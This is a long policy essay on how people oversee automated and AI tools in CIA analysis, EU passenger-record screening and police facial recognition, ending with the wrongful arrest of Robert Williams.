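An intelligence analyst who doubts a claim about a foreign minister's plans may have nothing to look up, unlike a security analyst, who can usually look up a disputed address. The claim rests on a few secret reports of uneven quality, and much of the analyst's skill lies in keeping track of how good those reports are. AI tools now handle some of the material before the analyst reads it.

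### From a raw report to a published judgement

Intelligence services traditionally describe their work as a cycle of collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. Suppose a CIA analyst must judge whether a foreign army will move a brigade to its border this month. An officer abroad meets a source and writes up what the source said, how he could know it, how reliable he has been and what might motivate him. Other agencies supply intercepted calls and satellite images, which specialists translate or interpret. The analyst reads all this alongside the news and earlier assessments, then drafts a paper that opens with its key judgements, the few sentences a busy official is sure to read. Colleagues comment, managers review the draft, and the agency publishes it under its own name. Publication is the consequential decision because officials may then act on the paper.

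The rules for such papers are in ODNI's *ICD 203, Analytic Standards* (2015). ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Under the directive, analysts must base their work on all relevant information available, and their papers should meet nine "tradecraft standards", including these:

- Sourcing: identify the sources and methods behind a judgement, and describe what affects their quality, such as a source's access, motives and possible bias, the age of the information, and possible deception.
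- Uncertainty: state how likely an event is and how confident the analyst is in the basis for that estimate, and explain what causes the doubt.
- Assumptions: keep reported information apart from assumptions and judgements, and explain what follows if an important assumption is wrong.
- Alternatives: assess other plausible explanations, especially when uncertainty is high or an unlikely event would have a large impact.

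Analysts must express likelihood using fixed terms, each with a range of probabilities. The directive also permits a parallel set of terms, such as "probable" for "likely".

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood, since an analyst may think an attack unlikely on the basis of excellent sources or almost none. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, as in "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely." It does not define high, moderate or low confidence.

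The directive contains nothing about AI. One could read the duty to identify methods as covering a summary written by a language model, but nothing in the text settles the question.

### Tools already in use

According to *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, many managers of analysts had banned generative AI or severely limited it, often to narrow tasks such as summarising documents. The report argued that AI would transform all of intelligence analysis.

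The best-known tool since then is OSIRIS, which the CIA built for publicly available (open-source) material such as news and social media. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, it uses language models to summarize large volumes of this material, and analysts can then ask a chatbot about the summaries. ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC* reports that all 18 US intelligence agencies use it. An official quoted by AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, said of a platform, probably OSIRIS, that it returns results from data staff could not otherwise have used.

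If that is right, OSIRIS is easier to justify than software that closes tips. If nobody would have read a provincial newspaper anyway, nothing is lost when a summariser skips an article in it. The danger arises when analysts start to treat an empty result as evidence. An analyst who asks the chatbot about troop trains and gets no answer may believe she has checked the open sources, as the directive requires, when she has checked only what the software retrieved.

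At the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, software helps with triage by identifying speakers and translating from more than 90 languages, according to the same Cipher Brief article. Pre-selection is harder to detect here, because if the software mistranslates a veiled threat as small talk, the call ranks low and no linguist hears it. An analyst who doesn't speak the language can't check the translation, so verification takes up the linguists' time that the software was supposed to save.

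The NSA wants to go further. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects tasks that take days or weeks to go "much faster". Deputy director Tim Kosiba promised that a human would always "double-, triple-check" the models' output, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. He was speaking about legal compliance, though, and checking a model's output does not cover calls that the model ranked too low for anyone to hear.

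### The CIA's plan for AI "coworkers"

On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, described a broader plan to put AI assistants into the platforms where the agency's analysts work, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. The assistants will help with triage, flag trends for analysts to examine, help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the tradecraft standards. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

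Other CIA officials divide the work in the same way. In ClearanceJobs' *What AI Looks Like Inside the CIA* (2026), Larry Taxson, who is responsible for delivering the agency's digital capabilities, assigns triage, sorting and surfacing patterns to AI and leaves judgement and critical thinking to officers. Lakshmi Raman, speaking as the agency's chief AI officer, said that critical decisions stay with people, according to GovCIO Media's *CIA’s Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*.

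Each of the tasks Ellis listed nonetheless settles something that an analyst would otherwise have had to decide:

| The assistant's task | What it can settle unnoticed | What an analyst needs in order to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Which reports nobody reads | A sample of the low-ranked reports |
| Flagging trends | Which changes count as a trend | The full series, including quiet periods |
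| Drafting key judgements | The likelihood term and the leading explanation | The source reports |
| Comparing a draft with the standards | Whether a source description is good enough | The draft and the source reports |

Having AI draft key judgements is hard to reconcile with the promise that it won't do the thinking, because choosing "likely" over "roughly even chance" is a large part of the judgement. When a draft already says "likely", the analyst needs a reason to remove the word rather than a reason to write it. Analysts could guard against this with little effort by writing down a probability before opening the draft, which is similar to Talbert's proposal for targeting analysts.

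CIA director John Ratcliffe said in June that the agency could not wait for a "risk-free approach" and would take smart risks and correct course (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). This policy is sensible where mistakes soon come to light, but forecasting errors often don't. If a paper gives a 70% chance that a brigade will move and the brigade stays in its barracks, the forecast may still have been right. If events the agency calls 70% likely actually happen 60% of the time, it would need about 170 such forecasts with known outcomes to have a good chance of noticing, by the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power).

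### The report that AI generated

In the same speech, Ellis said that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts of that report differ on the point that matters most here:

- Government Executive reported that the agency had used AI to generate it, without describing anyone's part in the process.
- The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying a story in Politico, called it the agency's "first fully autonomous intelligence report". It attributed the claim to Ellis but did not quote him.
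- Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) stated in its opening sentence that no human was involved. Two paragraphs later it was less sure, and wrote that the report "may be" the first of that kind. It quoted nobody for either version.

These accounts establish that a senior official said AI had generated a report, and that he presented this as a first for the CIA. They are some evidence that software wrote the whole text, but people may still have posed the question, chosen the material, compared the text with its sources or approved its release. The accounts omit the report's subject and whether anyone outside the agency received it.

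The word "report" can mean a tidied account of what one source said or an analytic paper containing a forecast. A program that fills in a standard form about the ships in a harbour makes far fewer judgements than one that predicts an invasion. Only analytic products have to meet the standards in Directive 203.

Ellis also said, according to The Decoder, that people will continue to make the important decisions. The report conflicts with that promise only if nobody at the agency decided to release it, and no public account says that was the case. The question of whether a person made the decision will come up again, because some AI products already reach policymakers with minimal human involvement, according to The Cipher Brief.

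### Who is responsible under the June 2026 memorandum

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It orders military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and replaces a Biden administration memorandum. Its main sentence on human responsibility keeps commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for meeting certain obligations.

The two sentences before the accountability clause set out those obligations. Agencies may not develop or use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and their use of AI must respect civil liberties and privacy law. An honest but badly wrong forecast about a brigade would break none of these rules. Agency heads would still answer for such a forecast under their ordinary authority, which the memorandum leaves intact, but the accountability clause does not add to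 that responsibility.

The memorandum's public text does not require a person to review AI output before anyone relies on it. The nearest provision requires systems to be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. An agency could satisfy that definition by watching for errors after publication. A review rule may exist elsewhere. The memorandum called for a classified annex and a policy on governing AI in national security systems by 3 September, and for standard testing methods by 3 October.

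The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists clear lines of accountability among the memorandum's aims. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets it as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing speed. The memorandum's text only partly supports this last reading. It tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to supply the most advanced models "without delay", but it also sets deadlines for rules on governance, risk management and testing. It names the senior officials accountable for AI but doesn't guarantee analysts the time or means to check it.

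### How a summary loses a caveat

In a hypothetical version of the earlier example, the analyst has two reports about the brigade. In the first, from a CIA officer, a businessman says a friend in the defence ministry told him the brigade will move by the end of the month. In the second, from an allied service, a ministry official says the same. According to a source note at the top of the allied report, this official is the businessman's friend, so both reports rest on one person's word.

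1. The analyst pastes the main text of both reports into an AI assistant and leaves out the source notes.
2. The assistant summarises: "Two sources report that the brigade will move by the end of the month."
3. It drafts a key judgement: "The brigade is likely to move to the border this month."
4. It compares the draft with the tradecraft standards. The draft cites two reports, uses an approved likelihood term and considers a routine exercise as an alternative, so it passes.
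5. A manager reads a clear, well-supported paragraph and approves it.

The missing line changes the answer. Suppose that before reading either report, the analyst put the chance of a move at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that an informed person is three times as likely to say the brigade will move when it will as when it won't. One such claim raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%, which is "unlikely" in the directive's terms. Two independent claims raise them to 9 to 4, or 69%, which is "likely".

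Daniel Suitor, a former government targeting analyst, describes this kind of loss in ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*. He says that an analyst who pastes only the body of a report into an AI tool knows what she left out, but the reviewer does not. Suitor works for a company that sells AI systems to intelligence agencies, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but the explanation doesn't rely on his word. The loss can happen even when the model works correctly, since the assistant in the example accurately summarised everything it received.

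Alternatively, the analyst could paste in both reports in full, and the model could drop the source note to keep the summary short. She wouldn't know about the omission either, unless she reread the originals. Summarising was one of the few uses that cautious managers still allowed in 2024, presumably because it seemed to involve the least judgement.

A companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, already covers this. It requires analysts to take their descriptions of secret sources from the source documents, and to indicate and explain any substantial change. But the manager can find a breach only by opening the reports. If two reports take five minutes to check, a paper that cites 40 would take an hour and forty minutes. Linking each sentence to its source would speed this up, but a manager who followed the links and read only the main text would find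 that both reports do predict the move, and would still not see what the draft had left out. The screenshots in the university's security tickets have the same limitation.

Software could do better if it had the full originals. A program could list every caveat in the source notes that is missing from the draft, and the manager could read that list in a minute or two. The CIA's plan to build assistants into its analytic platforms may help, since analysts would no longer have to paste text from one system into another. That depends on whether the assistant receives the source notes and the reviewer can see what it dropped.

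Caveats were getting lost long before AI. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that finished documents normally omit the alternatives an analyst considered and the source biases she weighed. It argues that AI now makes it practical to record each step, making the product a searchable log of the analysis. Suitor wants a similar record to accompany the work, including the customer's original question, the source context, the evidence for and against, earlier judgements, and which AI proposals the analyst accepted or rejected.

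A complete log would preserve the missing source note, but a manager with twenty minutes will not read a log longer than the paper. A short list of dropped caveats would be more useful for everyday review, and the log more useful for working out afterwards why a judgement was wrong.

### Delegation and fluent text

*Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, has published quite different views of AI in intelligence work. *AI and Expertise* (September 2026), by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence itself as delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so they delegate their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. On this view, an analyst who gives some of her reading to an AI tool extends an existing chain of delegation. She is even better placed than the policymaker, because she can open the reports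 behind a summary, while the policymaker can seldom examine the evidence. In the same issue, Schlickenmaier's *Software-Defined Intelligence* warns that US intelligence risks becoming obsolete unless it changes radically.

Using a model resembles delegating to a junior colleague, except that the colleague can explain an omission. If he left out the source note, the analyst can ask why and adjust how much she relies on him. A model will also generate a reason, but that reason may be unrelated to what caused the omission.

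Policymakers may find it reassuring when several agencies reach the same view, and Directive 203 requires agencies to tell them about significant differences. But if all 18 agencies use the same summariser, they may all miss the same article. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it appears, and they would have no differences to report.

The journal published a contrary concern in June 2026, that analysts may give AI text too much weight because it sounds authoritative, especially when they are short of time. A well-organised draft used to be some evidence that its author had thought the subject through. Reviewers can now infer little from the quality of the prose, because a language model writes equally well about strong and weak evidence. AI can also influence an analysis before drafting begins. An analyst who asks a model for possible explanations may go on to choose only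 among those it offers, in which case the model has pre-selected the ideas. Junior analysts may also lose the exchanges with mentors in which they learn to judge.

Proposed remedies include labelling the AI's contributions and recording the prompts, using several models, and requiring formal dissent. Labels would help an investigator more than a reviewer, who could know that AI wrote a paragraph without knowing which caveat is missing from it. Several models might suggest a wider range of explanations, but they would all miss the source note if nobody gave it to them.

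Some changes under discussion would also leave fewer chances to catch errors. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), also in the journal, proposes that collection, analysis and dissemination run at the same time, with AI connecting them. This could get warnings to officials sooner. But each handover now gives another person a reason to read the work, and a continuous process would need to add such reviews deliberately.

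### No public trial with working analysts

Resolving the dispute depends largely on knowing how often reviewers catch mistakes in AI-assisted drafts compared with drafts that people wrote unaided. No controlled test of this with working intelligence analysts appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Ellis said the CIA had more than 300 AI projects last year, and Suitor says the agency's analysts now triage information faster, but neither account includes error rates. For an older study, *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues interviewed six experienced analysts about how they make decisions. Such interviews can guide the design of a tool, but they cannot show whether it makes analysts more accurate.

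The closest evidence is the Microsoft trial, where analysts often accepted an AI agent's wrong verdict that an email was harmless. But they were judging single emails in a short experiment, while several people read a CIA paper over days or weeks. Those readers might catch more errors, or each might assume that someone else had checked the sources.

A similar trial would be feasible. Researchers could give reviewers drafts on invented subjects, some written by analysts alone and some with an AI assistant, and remove an important caveat from each. They would measure how many reviewers noticed the omission and how long it took them. With one draft per reviewer, about 80 reviewers in each group would give a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60% in the share who noticed.

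The agencies could also learn from reviews they already conduct. Directive 203 requires every agency to regularly evaluate its own analytic products against the standards, and ODNI prepares findings from its wider reviews for Congress. If evaluators recorded which products an AI assistant had helped to draft, they could compare the quality of sourcing in those products with that in the rest. The comparison would be imperfect, since analysts would probably use the assistant more for routine papers, and evaluators would have to open the source reports to find any missing caveats.

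## Airline passenger screening: EU law requires human review of every match

Under European law, when software matches an airline passenger to a watchlist or a risk pattern, a human officer must review the match before the police receive it. The public text of the US memorandum contains no such requirement.

The software works on passenger name records (PNR), the booking files that airlines keep for their own business. A record can include the traveller's name, itinerary, seat, luggage, contact details, travel agent and means of payment. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016) requires airlines to send these records to a national passenger information unit for every flight into or out of the EU. Member states can extend this requirement to flights within the EU. The unit may use the records only to combat terrorism and a list of serious crimes.

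### From a booking to a match

Airlines send the records 24 to 48 hours before departure and again after boarding closes. The unit's software can then make two kinds of comparison.

One check compares passenger data with databases, such as national watchlists, the Schengen Information System (a police database that European countries share) and Interpol's list of stolen and lost travel documents. Suppose Anna Novak is flying from Istanbul to Frankfurt, and the police are looking for a woman of that name. The software reports a match.

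The other comparison is with pre-determined criteria, which are search rules that people write based on past investigations. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), a review of the directive's first two years, gives the example of passengers on a known drug-trafficking route who bought their tickets at the last minute with cash. Other warning signs are a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose, or luggage that doesn't suit the length of the stay. These rules can identify people no police force is looking for. The directive requires the rules to be targeted, proportionate and specific, and forbids basing them on race, religion, political opinions or health, among other things.

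When a traveller matches nothing, no human reviews the result. The European Commission counts it as a safeguard that nobody looks further into the data of the vast majority of passengers. This protects their privacy, but the software also misses people. In some member states, travel agencies and tour operators make up to half of all flight bookings, and they usually give the airline little more than a name. A rule about cash payments or shared credit cards can't match a booking that lacks those details. The directive requires human review only of matches, so it doesn't make anyone responsible for finding people the software missed.

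### What happens after a match

Under the directive, the unit must review each match individually "by non-automated means". An officer would compare Anna Novak's date of birth and passport number, if the airline has supplied them, with those in the police notice. The officer needs to take some care, because passengers type in the booking data themselves. If the notice is about a different woman, the officer rejects the match. The unit may store that result to avoid the same false match on her next flight.

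If human review confirms the match, the unit sends it to the police, customs or another competent authority, which decides whether to arrest the passenger, search her luggage, watch her or do nothing. The directive forbids that authority from taking a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person, or significantly affects them, "only by reason of the automated processing". The European Commission cites an extra airport check as an example of an adverse effect.

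The police therefore make the consequential decision, and the unit's officer decides whether the police hear about the traveller. The people who write the criteria have already determined which previously unsuspected travellers the officer considers.

### How many matches the reviewers reject

In 2019, the software matched 0.59% of the passengers whose data the units had collected, and the units passed on 0.11% after review. Reviewers therefore rejected about 81% of the matches, or about 4,800 of the 5,900 per million passengers. A high share of false matches is normal when the people sought are rare.

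The German government gave more recent figures in reply to parliamentary questions. The figures appear in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026).

| | Matched | Passed on after review | Share of matches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member states, 2018 | 0.25% of passengers | 0.04% of passengers | 84% |
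| Member states, 2019 | 0.59% of passengers | 0.11% of passengers | 81% |
| Germany, 2024 | 214,240 cases | 89,982 cases | 58% |
| Germany, 2025 | 247,042 cases | 100,406 cases | 59% |

The lower German rejection rates don't show that matching has improved since 2019. Germany counts several hits on the same passenger and flight as one case. The Commission's percentages combine countries at different stages of building their systems, and the Commission concedes that the statistics are not fully standardised. EDRi (2020), a network of digital-rights groups, complained of an "appalling lack of evidence" and said the Commission seemed to rely solely on information from member states. The Commission had also visited six countries and commissioned a study of compliance, but the study's information on practice came from a questionnaire to national authorities.

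What happened to the German cases after review is only partly known. In 2025, border and customs officers took 12,819 measures after meeting a passenger and confirming that he or she was the person sought:

- Targeted open checks: 5,408
- Establishing a person's whereabouts: 2,848
- Police observation or covert checks: 2,549
- Arrests: 1,556
- Refusals of entry: 458

Another 76,204 referrals, apparently about three quarters of the unit's total, concerned objects the police were looking for, presumably passports in many cases. The government has not evaluated the results of these referrals.

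heise online's *BKA* calls the success rate low, because 548 million records led to only 1,525 arrests in 2024. That comparison makes the yield look worse than it is, since airlines send several records for each passenger. Per passenger, it was about one arrest in 100,000. Whether that justifies screening everyone is a political question, but the arrests do show that some of the matches the reviewers confirmed were right. No comparable figure shows how many of the matches they rejected were real.

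### What a reviewer can check, and in how much time

The German unit has 100 posts. If every member of staff worked 1,600 hours a year and only reviewed matches, they could spend about 39 minutes on each one. The true average must be lower, because the unit also handled 7,120 requests to search older records in 2025. But even 13 minutes would be enough to compare a date of birth and a passport number.

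A match with the criteria is much harder to check. Suppose a student buys a ticket to Bogotá the night before departure and pays in cash. The officer can confirm that the software applied the rule correctly, but that shows only how the student booked, not whether he is a courier. The officer can look at the student's earlier trips or at who else is on the booking, but will often find nothing that settles the question.

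Nearly all German matches are of the easier kind. In 2025, database comparisons produced 242,427 cases and the criteria 4,615, or 1.9% of the total. The government does not publish separate rejection rates, but the totals imply that officers rejected between 58.6% and 60.5% of the database cases, depending on how many criteria cases they forwarded. Their rejection rate for criteria cases could be anything from zero to 100%. The list of measures doesn't narrow that range, because it covers only people the authorities were already seeking.

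### What the Court of Justice requires of the reviewer

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human-rights association, challenged Belgium's passenger-record law, and the country's Constitutional Court referred questions about the directive to the Court of Justice of the EU. The Court of Justice upheld the directive in its judgment of 21 June 2022 (case C-817/19) but interpreted it strictly.

The directive requires the officer to verify whether the police need to act. The Court set a stricter test. As the European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) explains, the unit must not pass on a match unless the review finds something that could support a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. Rejection is therefore the default. If the officer looks into the student's trip and finds nothing either way, the unit should not pass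 his match to the police, though a reviewer who deferred to the software would.

The Court also required clear, precise and objective criteria for the officers' reviews. It cited the fairly large number of false matches and the need for officers in the same unit to treat similar passengers alike and without discrimination. The software may not use ethnic origin, but an officer who sees a name and a nationality could easily reintroduce it by clearing one last-minute traveller and referring another to the police. Written criteria, such as checking for a return ticket and previous trips, make that harder to do and easier to detect afterwards. The unit must also document its reviews. If the officer and the software reach different conclusions, the police must, where relevant, give preference to the officer's.

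The more exact the review criteria are, the less room the officer has for judgment and the more the review resembles a second automated check. But if officers relied on instinct instead, nobody could check whether that instinct was sound or prejudiced.

### Why self-learning systems are excluded

Scoop's *In A Bittersweet Ruling, EU Court Of Justice Allows EU-wide Border Surveillance* summarises another part of the judgment as a ban on self-learning systems in the steps that lead to automated profiling. The Court's wording is slightly narrower, excluding machine learning that can change the assessment process, particularly the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review. The Court gave two main reasons. The directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined", which they no longer are if they change by themselves. It may also be impossible to understand why such a program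 matched someone, in which case the officer could not review the reasons for the match and the passenger could not contest them in court.

The first of these reasons would not exclude a model that learns from past cases, gets official approval and then stays fixed, because its criteria would be determined in advance. But the second would apply to any model whose workings are too opaque to explain, whether or not it is still learning. A unit using such a model would struggle to meet the Court's requirement that matches be reviewable.

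Human control of the criteria does not seem to have stopped Germany from updating them. According to the Deutscher Bundestag, Germany had 83 patterns in use on 13 October 2025, and 66 of them were less than a year old. The oldest had been in use since December 2021. It may have lasted because it works well or because it was overlooked. The directive requires regular review of the criteria, but the published list doesn't show the results of those reviews.

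The European Data Protection Board would go further than the Court's rule on passing on matches. In its view, the facts used to target travellers must be capable of supporting a reasonable suspicion before screening starts. Taken literally, this would rule out many weak patterns, such as paying cash for a late ticket, which is hardly suspicious on its own. It would also make the officer's task easier, because the match would come with a reason strong enough to examine.

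### When the score is the decision

A rule against purely automated decisions is easy to evade if a person approves whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice addressed a version of this problem in SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman wanted to know how the agency had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

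The case concerned Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court held that calculating the score is itself such a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the lender would be responsible for a decision it couldn't explain, and the agency that could explain it would fall outside the rule.

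Under SCHUFA, how people use a score matters as well as who signs the decision. If a hospital clerk formally assigns appointments but follows a program's ranking in 99 of 100 cases, the ranking may well count as the decision. The proportion isn't conclusive, though, because a clerk who examined every case and usually agreed with an accurate program would produce the same record. The Court did not set a percentage above which reliance counts as strong.

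The judgment does not apply directly to passenger screening, because separate EU data-protection rules govern the police. Those rules restrict automated decisions in a similar way, so a court might well apply the same reasoning. The German database matches would probably satisfy that test, since officers reject more than half of them, but the criteria matches might not if officers turn out to forward nearly all of them.

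### What the AI Act adds

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on what is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor how it operates
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
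- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles describe a capable overseer in some detail, but they don't require anyone to measure how often the overseer catches an error. It is also hard to check whether a person is "aware" of automation bias, and awareness may not be enough to prevent it.

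A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 5% of false matches, two independent reviewers will both confirm only 0.25% of them. But if the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and goes along with it nine times in ten, they will both confirm 4.5%, so the second review adds little unless it is separate. Requiring two confirmations also means missing more true matches, because two independent reviewers who each confirm 90% of true matches will both confirm only 81%.

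EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum uses. A false match could do some of the worst harm in these uses, including when police treat a face match as a lead.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification, many police uses and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

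Even then, Article 14 may not cover much passenger screening. According to the Act's preamble, the definition of AI should leave out systems that only execute rules written by people, so watchlist lookups and hand-written patterns probably fall outside it. The review duties in the directive and the Court's judgment apply whether or not the software counts as AI.

### Real judgement or a signature?

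Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks such rules mostly fail. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people can't do what the policies expect of them. Research suggests that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often override it when it is right. He also argued that the rules make matters worse by making an unreliable tool seem safe. When something goes wrong, the official who approved the output gets the blame, although an agency chose the tool and a company built it.

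Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for the decision at all and to show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case.

German passenger screening is a fairly strong counterexample to Green's first objection, at least for watchlists. Officers rejected 146,636 cases in 2025, which would not have happened if they had merely signed off on matches. Without their review, the police would have received about two and a half times as many cases, and many more travellers would have been questioned because of someone else's name. But comparing identities is about the easiest kind of review, and much of the evidence behind Green's view concerns predictions, which are harder to check. The criteria matches are closer to predictions, and for those the public figures support neither side.

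The Ligue des droits humains judgment also partly meets Green's demand that governments ask whether a tool is suitable before they assign someone to supervise it. The Court excluded self-learning systems, partly because no officer could review their matches properly. Excluding these systems helps reviewers more than telling them to be careful would.

Another argument for the rules is that courts can enforce them. Officers must leave a record that a judge may read, which gives them a reason to do more than sign off on a match. According to the European Data Protection Board, passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, though not necessarily to see them during the administrative procedure. If a court reviews the decision, both the court and the passenger must be able to examine the criteria and all the evidence, although the passenger's access can be limited when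 state security is at risk.

This only works if someone brings a case. Anna Novak might complain if the police took her aside in Frankfurt, but she would have to suspect that a database match was the cause. People under covert observation won't complain, because they don't know about it. An administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled against the German system in 2022, but heise online reports that the ruling has had hardly any practical effect.

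Reviewers would also judge better if they learned how their cases ended. Staff in the passenger units told the European Commission that they needed this feedback to adjust their methods, but in some countries they received little. The police cited confidentiality, unfinished investigations and data protection as reasons for not sharing it. In one member state, the authorities believed they had no legal basis for telling the unit how a case ended, because doing so would itself be processing personal data.

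## Facial recognition: a computer match as an investigative lead

When detectives have only a thief's face on a security video, facial recognition software can suggest who he might be. They have nothing as exact to compare as a date of birth, which an officer can use to check whether an airline passenger is the woman on a watchlist. US police forces have long described the software's suggestion as an investigative lead, meaning a reason to investigate someone but not grounds to arrest him.

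### From a video still to a warrant

King (2023), in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*, explains how a police search works. King is a biometrics researcher whom lawyers for Robert Williams hired after Detroit police wrongly arrested Williams. A search goes roughly as follows:

1. A detective submits a picture of the unknown person, called the probe image.
2. Software finds the face and turns its features into a template, which is a mathematical description of it.
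3. The software compares this template with those of the photographs in a database, such as mugshots and driving licences, and gives each photograph a similarity score.
4. It displays the highest-scoring photographs in order, as a candidate list.
5. An examiner compares the candidates with the probe image by eye and selects one or none.
6. A detective receives the selected name as a lead and looks for other evidence. If there is enough to show probable cause, the detective requests an arrest warrant.

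The search determines whom the police consider arresting before they make the consequential decision of whether to arrest. The software narrows millions of photographs to a few hundred, and the examiner picks one of those.

### Why a search nearly always finds someone

A similarity score is not the probability that two photographs show the same person. An agency can set a minimum score, so that some searches return nobody, or it can have the software return a fixed number of candidates, however low they score. The Michigan State Police apparently chose the fixed number, since each of its two algorithms returned either 243 candidates or none. All 243 are wrong if the culprit has no photograph in the database, and 242 are wrong if he has one there and it makes the list.

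A threshold helps less in a large database. Suppose one stranger in a million looks enough like the thief to score above the threshold. The chance of finding such a lookalike in a file of 500 mugshots is about one in 2,000. Michigan's database, which held about 49 million photographs in 2019, would contain about 49 lookalikes.

Poor images make this worse. As the probe image loses detail, the right person's score falls towards those of lookalikes, so even a culprit who is in the database may rank below a lookalike.

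### How Detroit police came to arrest Robert Williams

On 2 October 2018, a man in a baseball cap took five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. On 9 January 2020, police arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. According to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case summary by the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, he had been nowhere near the shop. NPR (2020) reported that civil-rights experts knew of no earlier case in which a false facial recognition match had led to an American's arrest.

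Several people could have stopped the case before it reached him:

| Date | Decision | Who made it | Why it did not stop the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2019 | Search with a dark, angled still | Detroit's crime intelligence unit and a state police examiner | No quality rule blocked the search, though the examiner rated the image "poor" |
| By 11 March | Select Williams from 486 candidates | The same examiner | Eight of the 13 facial features on the form were wholly or partly hidden |
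| 11 March | Approve the selection | A state police supervisor | The supervisor saw only two photographs and replied in four minutes |
| 11 March | Forward the lead | Detroit's crime intelligence unit | Nobody there compared the faces again |
| 30 July | Pick Williams from six photographs | A security contractor | She had seen only the video |
| 25–28 August | Request and issue the warrant | A detective, then a magistrate | The request reported a "hit" and left out reasons for doubt |

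King estimates that the thief's eyes were 17 to 20 pixels apart in the image. Software vendors had told him that they could work with 35 pixels if everything else about the picture was nearly ideal. He argues that neither the software nor the examiner had enough detail to identify anyone at the lower resolution.

The search results also gave reasons to doubt the match. Williams came ninth on one algorithm's list and did not appear on the other's. The listed photograph came from an expired licence, while his newer licence photograph was also in the database but appeared on neither list. A separate search of the FBI's system returned no candidates, probably because the image was poor. The supervisor received only the probe image and the old licence photograph, so they could reject Williams but could not see that eight candidates had scored higher. In this case a person, the examiner, had pre-selected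 the candidate.

The lead report carried a warning in bold capitals that it was not a positive identification. The police had ten months, which was enough time to find out where Williams had been on the day of the theft. Four days after the arrest, the detective decided that Williams was not the man in the video, but he could have compared the two before asking for the warrant.

### Why the witness added so little

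The police had one more piece of evidence, the contractor's choice from the photo lineup. Kovera (2023), in *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues*, explains why it was nearly worthless. (Kovera, a psychologist, also wrote for Williams's side.) The contractor had not witnessed the theft, and she held a still from the video beside the photographs as she chose. She knew that facial recognition had produced a suspect. The lead detective, who knew which photograph was Williams's, stayed in the room.

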